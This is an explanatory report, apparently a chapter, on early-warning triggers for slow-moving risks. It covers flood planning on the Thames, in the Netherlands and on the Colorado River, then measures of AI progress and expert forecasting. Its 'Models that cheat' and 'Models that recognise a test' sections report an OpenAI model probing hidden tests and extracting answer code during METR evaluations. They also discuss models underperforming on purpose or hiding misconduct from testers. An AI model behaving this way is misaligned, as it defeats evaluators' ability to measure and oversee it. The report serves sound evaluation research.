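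Dewar acknowledges that it is hard to count the surprises a method has prevented. In late 2000 he told a manufacturer that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the company started too late for this to help much, and the market fell before it had finished.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making uses computers to test a plan in far more futures than a group of planners could discuss. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND study. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of conditions such as rainfall, population and cost. They record the futures in which the plan fails to meet its goals and look for the conditions those futures have in common. They then revise the plan to deal with those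 conditions and test it again.

One way to compare plans without agreed probabilities is to calculate regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for that future:

regret = cost of the plan − cost of the cheapest plan in the same future

The imaginary town is choosing between a low levee, a high levee, and a low levee with land reserved for raising it later. The table gives invented figures for the total cost of building and flood damage, with the regret in brackets.

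| | Floods stay as they are | Floods get somewhat higher | Floods get much higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low levee** | 10 (0) | 40 (0) | 100 (45) |
| **High levee** | 50 (40) | 50 (10) | 55 (0) |
| **Low levee and land** | 15 (5) | 45 (5) | 65 (10) |

The low levee with land is not the cheapest plan in any of the three futures, but its regret never exceeds 10, while each of the other plans has a regret of at least 40 in one of them. A council that can't agree on how the river will change could still agree on this plan. The analysts would next look for futures in which it fails, and would probably find those in which floods grow faster than the town can raise the levee. (Capability-based planning, a related method, prepares abilities that would be useful in many futures.)

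David Groves and colleagues (2013) used the method for a federal study of the Colorado River, which supplies water to nearly 40 million people. They found that Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, tended to fall too low when the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and its average over the driest eight years was below 13 million. These conditions also serve as signposts because water managers can watch for them.

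A plan that fails in 300 of 1,000 simulated futures does not therefore have a 30 per cent chance of failing, because the analysts chose which futures to simulate and could have included more dry ones. Like the nuclear precursor scores, the method also misses any danger left out of its model.

### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel, Warren Walker and Judith ter Maat (2013) developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method that combines signposts and triggers with a map of possible next steps. Planners first work out the conditions in which each measure would stop meeting its goal. These conditions are the measure's "adaptation tipping point", which is different from a tipping point in the climate. Planners then use climate scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive.

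Suppose the town's levee protects it until flood levels have risen by 30 centimetres. A raised levee would protect it up to a rise of 80 centimetres, and a channel that diverts the river around the town would protect it up to 150 centimetres.

| Measure | Limit | Lasts until, at 5 mm a year | Lasts until, at 10 mm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Present levee** | 30 cm | Year 60 | Year 30 |
| **Raised levee** | 80 cm | Year 160 | Year 80 |
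| **Diversion channel** | 150 cm | Year 300 | Year 150 |

A pathway map looks like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends where the measure reaches its limit, and stations mark where the town can change to another line. From the present levee, the town can move to the raised levee and later to the channel, or straight to the channel. If it lets people build houses behind the levee, it loses the route through the raised levee.

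The trigger has to come well before the limit. If flood levels rise at a steady rate,

trigger = limit − (rate of rise × years needed to decide and build)

Suppose the town needs 15 years to raise the levee. If flood levels rise by 5 millimetres a year, work must start when they have risen by 22.5 centimetres. If they rise by 10 millimetres a year, it must start at 15 centimetres. If the town sets the trigger for the slow rate and the fast one occurs, it will have only 7.5 years to finish the work. A cautious town would set the trigger at 15 centimetres. If the rise then turned out to be slow, the town would start work in year 30 instead of year 45 and pay for the levee 15 years earlier than necessary.

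The method suits changes that are slow and measurable, and choices that stay available for decades. It is less useful if conditions can jump from well below the trigger to beyond the limit, as they might if the Atlantic circulation collapsed.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-documented plan of this kind is the one the Environment Agency published in 2012 for adapting London's tidal flood defences to rising seas. The agency runs the Thames Barrier, which closes against storm tides, while walls along the river keep out ordinary high tides. A North Sea flood in 1953 killed more than 2,500 people in four countries and prompted the discussions that led to the barrier, which began operating in 1982 (both dates are from the IET, the engineering institution).

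The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier's future, including upgrading it, building a new one further downstream, and adding marshland to store flood water. The agency has calculated how high the walls must be at each stage. If the sea rises faster than expected, only the deadlines for reaching those heights change.

The agency also plans to secure land for every option until it chooses one, because land by the Thames is in great demand and a site used for other building would be hard to recover. Keeping these options open takes a lot of land. The two areas it is considering for a new barrier cover 11 square kilometres in total, though the barrier would need only part of one.

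The Thames Estuary plan has ten indicators, ranging from sea level and river flows to the number of people and properties on the floodplain (University of Southampton, *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade*, 2021). The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a review every five years and an updated plan every ten. The first review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that the sea had recently been rising slightly faster than the plan projected, but within the range it allowed for, and did not change the plan's dates. The 2021 review found that the rise had accelerated over recent decades and that the defences were wearing out faster.

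The agency changed several dates in 2023, which it lists in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise the walls downstream of the barrier** | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| **Time to plan the downstream work** | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| **Raise the walls upstream of the barrier** | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| **Choose the barrier's replacement or upgrade** | By 2050 | By 2040 |
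| **Have it in operation** | By 2070 | By 2070 |

Two of these changes concern response time rather than the sea. The 2012 plan allowed 20 years to design, approve and build whatever would follow the present barrier. The update allows 30, close to the 29 years between the 1953 flood and the year the present barrier entered service.

The earlier date for the upstream walls has more to do with maintenance than with the barrier's height. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often to stop ordinary high tides from spilling over the walls upstream. Brand and Haigh say that closures must average no more than 50 a year to leave time for maintenance. They describe a simulation tool that projects future closures and has helped the agency set its deadlines. With higher walls, the barrier could close less often and stay reliable for longer.

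The number of closures is also an imperfect indicator of sea-level rise. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, but Carbon Brief reports that 38 of the 43 closures by mid-February were to relieve river flooding and only five were against the tide. Anyone who used the total to measure sea-level rise would have raised a false alarm. The agency intends to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods, which will reduce the number of closures but increase the risk of flooding in parts of west London.

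The 2070 date came into doubt in August 2026. Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that senior agency officials have told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates close more often than anticipated. If a replacement still takes 30 years, the government should choose it between 2020 and 2030, 10 to 20 years before the 2040 deadline. The officials' warning is not yet a revised plan, and the barrier's estimated lifespan has been extended before, as its designers expected it to last only until 2030. But the case for waiting until 2040 depends heavily on the 2070 date. According to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*, the agency has said that its work on the options could lead to a decision before 2040.

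Money and authority may be harder to arrange than monitoring. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole plan from 2023 to 2100, including replacing the barrier, at £16.2 billion, about 50 per cent more than in 2012. But the IET reports a *Financial Times* estimate of at least £20 billion for the replacement alone. According to the agency's *Have your say on future of Thames Estuary flood risk*, it is responsible for only 12 per cent of the estuary's more than 3,000 flood defences. Others own most of the walls upstream and will have to raise them by 2050.

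### Signals in the Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands started its Delta Programme in 2010 to protect the country from floods and droughts. A law requires the government to report on it to parliament every year and to maintain a dedicated fund, so Dutch planners have a steadier source of money than the Thames planners. They reassess the main strategies every six years.

A group of experts from Dutch water, weather and planning institutes looks for signals that the strategies may need to change. Haasnoot, Susan van 't Klooster and Jos van Alphen (2018) describe how to choose such signals. The highest water level each year matters most for safety, but it varies so much that a trend can take decades to show. Average sea level varies less and shows a trend sooner. Ice loss in Antarctica may give an even earlier warning, though its link to sea level on the Dutch coast is less certain.

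That earlier kind of signal arrived in 2016, when Robert DeConto and David Pollard calculated that melting in Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100. The Dutch government commissioned a study of what such a rise would mean for the programme, and then a research programme on sea-level rise, instead of starting to build higher defences. When the strategies came up for review in 2020, it kept their main direction. DeConto and his colleagues published a smaller estimate for this century in 2021. Research was a sensible response to a weak signal about a very large danger, because it cost little compared with new sea defences and shortened the time needed to plan them.

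### When a plan reaches its trigger

British and Dutch planners have each monitored a plan for more than a decade and changed its dates when the evidence changed. Neither group has yet had to replace a major barrier in response to a signal, so their experience doesn't show whether the warning will come early enough.

In 2007 the federal government and the seven states that share the Colorado River agreed on cuts that would start if Lake Mead was forecast to fall to 1,075 feet above sea level. In August 2021 a forecast met that condition for the first time, and the cuts took effect the following January. Together with further cuts that the states had added in 2019, they reduced Arizona's annual allocation by about 18 per cent. The parties did not have to negotiate the cuts during the drought because they had agreed to them in advance.

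But the cuts were too small to stop the reservoir from falling. The river's flow since 2000 had averaged well below the 15 million acre-feet that Groves and his colleagues had identified as dangerous. In June 2022 the federal government asked the states to save another 2 to 4 million acre-feet a year, several times the cuts already triggered. The states had prepared no option that large and took until May 2023 to agree on a smaller one.

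## Measured indicators of AI progress

The Colorado River states could tie their water cuts to the level of Lake Mead because they all read the same gauge. Researchers have no single shared measure of AI ability, so they use four kinds of measurement. The table lists them by how early they tend to change.

| Indicator | When it moves | What people use it to anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| **Investment and computing power** | Months or years before a model exists | More capable models |
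| **Benchmark scores** | When a developer first tests the model | Ability on similar problems |
| **Time horizons** | Later, since models master short tasks first | Long projects done without help |
| **Share of AI research done by AI** | Once researchers have put the model to work | Faster progress in general |

### Investment and computing power

A developer has to buy chips and build data centres before it can train a larger model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, gives three reasons to watch this spending. Computing power follows trends in the hardware business, investors are risking their own money, and scaling laws have held up well. A scaling law is a regular relationship between the computing power used to train a model and how well the model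 predicts text.

Developers measure that last quantity as perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time and proposed using the figure to pace development. But a developer who can predict the perplexity of next year's model can't tell from that figure whether the model could run a cyberattack.

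Limits on computing power can also be a reason to expect slower progress. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Developers have increased their spending on it very quickly, which they can't keep doing once it takes up a large share of their budgets. The post therefore expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, progress had instead sped up by October 2026. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that investigators from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. Someone tracking only training compute would therefore have missed the change.

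### How benchmarks expire

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of 50 research-level mathematics problems, of which the best model at the time solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated 14 months after its launch, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to separate a good model from a better one.

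Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how quickly a model learns to solve unfamiliar puzzles, rose even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a best score of 0.5 per cent when it released the benchmark in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent on 24 July. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the lower score comes from a neutral harness and the higher one from a harness that rival developers can't use. A planner who had set a trigger at 30 per cent would have had 41 days before the score more than doubled, even with the neutral harness.

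A saturated benchmark can't show further progress, just as the upstream gauge in the imaginary town couldn't distinguish a river at four metres from one at seven if its scale stopped at four. A benchmark that every model fails also can't show whether they are close to passing. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and that some of the questions leak into training data before then. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* adds that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for much later systems, because nobody has yet written tests hard enough for them.

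Epoch partly avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one index, so that new ones can measure progress as old ones saturate. But a single index hides differences between domains. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

The more important question is whether a model with a high score can do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Epoch is one small employer with unusual work, but a benchmark needs this kind of test before anyone uses its scores as a trigger.

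### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon to measure weak and strong models on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate. The AI model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

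chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50 per cent time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at a stricter success rate:

80 per cent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the model should succeed at 82 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of 12-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is only 71 minutes. That figure is the relevant one for an employer who needs dependable work, while the 12-hour horizon, or the horizon at an even lower success rate, is more relevant to someone worried about an attacker who can try repeatedly.

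METR (2026), a note by one of the method's designers, stresses that the figure measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI system can work alone, as people often assume. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who knew the code might need far less than two hours for a two-hour task. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

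Researchers use the time horizon to anticipate AI systems that can carry out long projects, including AI research, without help. Growth in the horizon seems fairly general across domains. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, competition mathematics and software, with doubling times of 2 to 6 months. The horizon is a weaker guide to ordinary work. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

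### Current readings and their limits

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks and recalculated its estimates.

| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 (March 2023 version)** | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| **GPT-5** | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

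The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR has few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just 5 of those. *How to game the METR plot* similarly complains that the readings for 2025 depended on 14 tasks of one to four hours. Since the topics of those tasks were public, a developer could raise its score by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

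When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon chart in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Its next major update, on 20 November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

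### Extrapolating the trend

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, anyone can project it forward:

later horizon = starting horizon × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. METR's January figures include three doubling times, each for a trend with a different start date.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Forecast for 5 February 2026 | Growth in a year |
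|---|---|---|---|
| **2024** | 89 days | 9.4 hours | 17 times |
| **2023** | 131 days | 7.9 hours | 7 times |
| **2019** | 196 days | 6.9 hours | 3.6 times |

METR later estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, above all three forecasts. Growing from Opus 4.5's estimated 320 minutes to 12 hours in 73 days requires a doubling about every 62 days. That doesn't prove that the trend had sped up, because the starting value is uncertain. If Opus 4.5's true horizon was between 170 and 729 minutes, the 89-day trend gives a forecast between 5 and 21 hours.

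The two readings also come from slightly different calculations. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, which lowered them by up to 20 per cent (METR, 2026). The 320-minute reading is from before the correction and the 12-hour reading is from after it. If the correction lowered the earlier reading by 10 per cent, the fastest forecast would drop to 8.5 hours and the miss would grow.

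The miss almost disappears when the tasks that METR has made public are excluded. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 then falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by only 5 to 10 per cent. The difference comes mainly from a handful of machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems. Errors in the estimated task lengths could matter nearly as much. METR has probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, and correcting for this might cut the original figure to around 7 hours 40 minutes, though METR is very unsure of that.

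Noise can hide the difference between a fast trend and a slow one over a few months, but over a year the fastest trend predicts nearly five times as much growth as the slowest. Forecasters who chose the slow trend have had to revise their forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher recalls that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher's own forecasts, made while Claude Opus 4.5 still led, soon seemed much too low.

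### Models that cheat

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The resulting estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these cheating attempts.

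| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count it as failure (METR's normal rule)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Leave those attempts out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count it as success** | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the largest value is nearly seven working weeks. A developer with a trigger at 40 hours would have had to act on two of these figures but not the third. There is a case for each rule. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but finding a hidden flaw in a test is also a worrying skill. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes most of the evidence on long tasks.

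METR treats none of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other scores supplied by OpenAI that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable judgement, but because METR used the trend to interpret the test, the test could not have revealed a break in the trend.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested, which could make its results too reassuring. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A model that recognises a test could behave better than it does in normal use, or deliberately do badly on a task where doing well would lead to restrictions.

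Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is honest if deceptive models can recognise the test. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model tends to deceive its users, and that a test detects 80 per cent of deceptive models and never flags an honest one. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive falls to about 5 per cent. But if deceptive models usually recognise the test, so that it detects only 10 per cent of them, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18 per cent.

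METR took some comfort that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI had found the misconduct, told METR about it and avoided training the model on its written reasoning, because such training might have taught it to hide its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if a later model shows far fewer of these faults, because that model might have learned to escape detection. Telling an honest model from one that hides its misconduct requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which a short test before release does not provide.

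### Growth between tests

A developer that tests its models every six months can be up to six months out of date. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon grows in that time by

2^(6/4) = 2.8 times

A model with a 12-hour time horizon at one test could have a successor with a 34-hour horizon by the next test. A horizon that doubles every 89 days would grow about 4.1 times over six months, compared with about 1.9 times if it doubles every 196 days. METR needs at least one to two weeks to estimate a horizon.

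As with the P-F interval for a worn bearing, the trigger has to allow for the gap between tests and the time needed to respond. Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before the horizon reaches 100 hours, tests every six months, and needs three months to install them. The horizon would grow 4.8 times in those nine months, so the developer must set its trigger at 21 hours. Until November 2026, METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure a horizon that long. Testing every month instead would raise the trigger to 50 hours, which is even further beyond what those tasks could reliably measure.

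Evaluators sometimes extend their conclusions to models they have not yet tested. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that small further improvements to similar models were also unlikely to create serious risks. When it later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend. Such conclusions are safe to rely on only while progress stays close to the trend. Companies also use their newest models internally for months before release, so outsiders who wait for a public model measure an earlier stage of progress.

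### AI research done by AI

If AI systems speed up AI research, better models arrive sooner and can speed up the next round of research even more. Sarma and colleagues call this acceleration the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in ability. No such runaway gain has happened, so nobody can check the indicator against past cases. Researchers can still test the first step, whether help from AI makes the next models arrive sooner.

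Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that the index rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models rate the work. A model may overrate work by another version of itself, and switching to a different rating model could change the index even if the work stayed the same. The index also measures who leads the work rather than how fast it proceeds, so it could rise a great deal before research gets any faster.

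OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks on their own. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

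The most detailed outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers examined test scores for released and unreleased models, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica reports that METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by the time of the study, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

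Most of the speed-up is not visible from outside Anthropic. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company's public models alone are compatible with one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace, so the case for a sustained acceleration depends on the unreleased models. Estimates of the speed-up had also been rising for weeks, from at least 1.5 times in the documents released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September to about 1.7 times in a later set. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had only ten working days of access and five tasks.

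### The evidence against rapid acceleration

Lorica notes that the figure of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but money also pays for staff, data and experiments.

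*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, so ten points on an index may be a small improvement in one part of the scale and a large one in another. A foot of water in Lake Mead, by contrast, is the same height whether the lake is full or nearly empty. If so, a steeper line on an AI index might mean that models have reached a part of the scale where points are easy to gain, rather than that the rate of progress has doubled. The same objection applies to claims that progress has slowed.

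The productivity gains that staff report are also much larger than the measured gain in progress. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while progress on the index roughly doubled. Either they overestimate how much the model helps, or much of the time they save does not lead to better models.

Naam's main evidence comes from real work. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those projections imply.

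Optimists and sceptics may read OpenAI's percentages differently because the 50 and 80 per cent horizons appear to have grown at different rates. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of the two ranges of task length gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October, a doubling roughly every five months. On the same curve, the 80 per cent horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. Two points can't show whether the curve is the right shape, and short tasks lie outside the data. Still, the pattern fits a plausible explanation, that agents now sometimes succeed at much longer tasks but are still unreliable at short ones. A company that wants to hand over its research needs reliability, though it may need less if it can run many attempts and discard the failures.

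Models also remain weak at parts of research that a computer can't score. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If choosing what to study is the hard part of research, high scores on well-defined tasks could overstate how close automation is.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Even people who saw the same private data disagreed about what it meant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section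 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Nuclear plants must by law report their faults, but access for groups like METR still depends on company policy. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to that of employees.

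## Expert forecasts and early warning signs for advanced AI

Test scores describe existing models, so planners also rely on expert forecasts to judge what later models might do. Psychologists have spent four decades measuring how accurate expert forecasts are. Most of that work concerns politics and economics, but it gives a fair idea of how far ahead people can predict events.

### How accuracy falls with distance

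Researchers usually grade a yes-or-no forecast with the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score measures forecasting error, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) calculated scores for 293 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. The market's prices scored 0.116, and the best AI model scored 0.195.

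Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts generally did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that present trends would continue. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy declined the further ahead they forecast, and was close to chance at five years.

Tetlock and Barbara Mellers then led a team of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015. Most questions were settled within a year. The best 2 per cent of volunteers, whom the team called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days. That is a large gain in skill, but it was measured over less than a year.

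The best long-range test of expert forecasting uses forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Borders and the list of nuclear-armed countries both change slowly, so a forecaster who expects no change is usually right. AI has been changing quickly, which makes it harder to forecast.

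Forecasters also get no feedback to learn from on questions that are decades away, and even the outcome may do little to show whose forecast was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.25 per cent and another puts it at 17 per cent. If no catastrophe happens, the first person will have given that outcome a 99.75 per cent chance and the second 83 per cent, so the evidence will favour the first forecast by a factor of only 1.2.

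*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* concedes that better methods may improve only forecasts one to five years ahead, but argues that even this could save many lives. One way to use short-range forecasting is to predict near-term events that bear on the long-term question.

### A tournament with AI questions

Even near-term AI progress has surprised good forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American research group, ran a tournament on threats to human survival, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Some of the questions were about progress on AI benchmarks. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7 per cent chance to the level of progress that later occurred on four benchmarks, and experts gave it 24.6 per cent, according to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

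The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave an 8.6 per cent chance. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

Anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would have got all four questions wrong, so the four failures are not independent. They still show that a good record of forecasting politics doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI. FRI also found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so we can't yet use the near-term record to tell whose long-range view to trust.

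### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) proposes that experts work together to identify early signs of major progress in AI, or of harm from it, by drawing a map of causes and effects. It calls these signs canaries, after the birds coal miners used to carry, which collapsed from poisonous gas before people did.

Suppose a group of experts lists the advances an AI system would need before it could run a company, then draws an arrow from each advance to any others it would make possible. Reliable long-term memory has arrows to planning, learning on the job and managing staff, while better speech has only one, to customer service. Memory is therefore the more useful early warning sign, because several other advances may soon follow it.

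Unlike a trend line, such a map can include an advance that nobody has measured yet. It can also give people outside the AI companies something specific to watch and debate, which is part of Cremer and Whittlestone's aim. But the map's accuracy depends on how well the experts understand how the advances depend on one another.

IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were of little use for anything else. Some people had expected that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world champion. People are likely to make the same mistake with other milestones, because the impressive tasks that computers master first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

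A warning sign, or "canary", must also leave enough time to respond. In 2020 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni suggested several, including self-driving cars and AI doctors, and expected ample time between their arrival and human-level AI. *New article from Oren Etzioni* objects that if the gap is short, people should start worrying well before any of these arrives. It may also be unclear whether one has arrived. For example, driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, but only in areas their operators have chosen.

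### Conditional trees

FRI's method starts with a question about the distant future and looks for earlier events that would change the forecast. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting a fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. They asked each person which earlier events would change their estimate most. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions, then asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction would change if it happened.

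A good question needs an event that is reasonably likely and that would change the forecast a lot. The value of information combines the two. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the forecaster is certain and 1 at 50 per cent:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the present forecast of the distant outcome and q is the chance of the nearer event. The forecast becomes p₁ if the event happens and p₀ if it doesn't. The value of information is the average amount by which learning whether the event happens would reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

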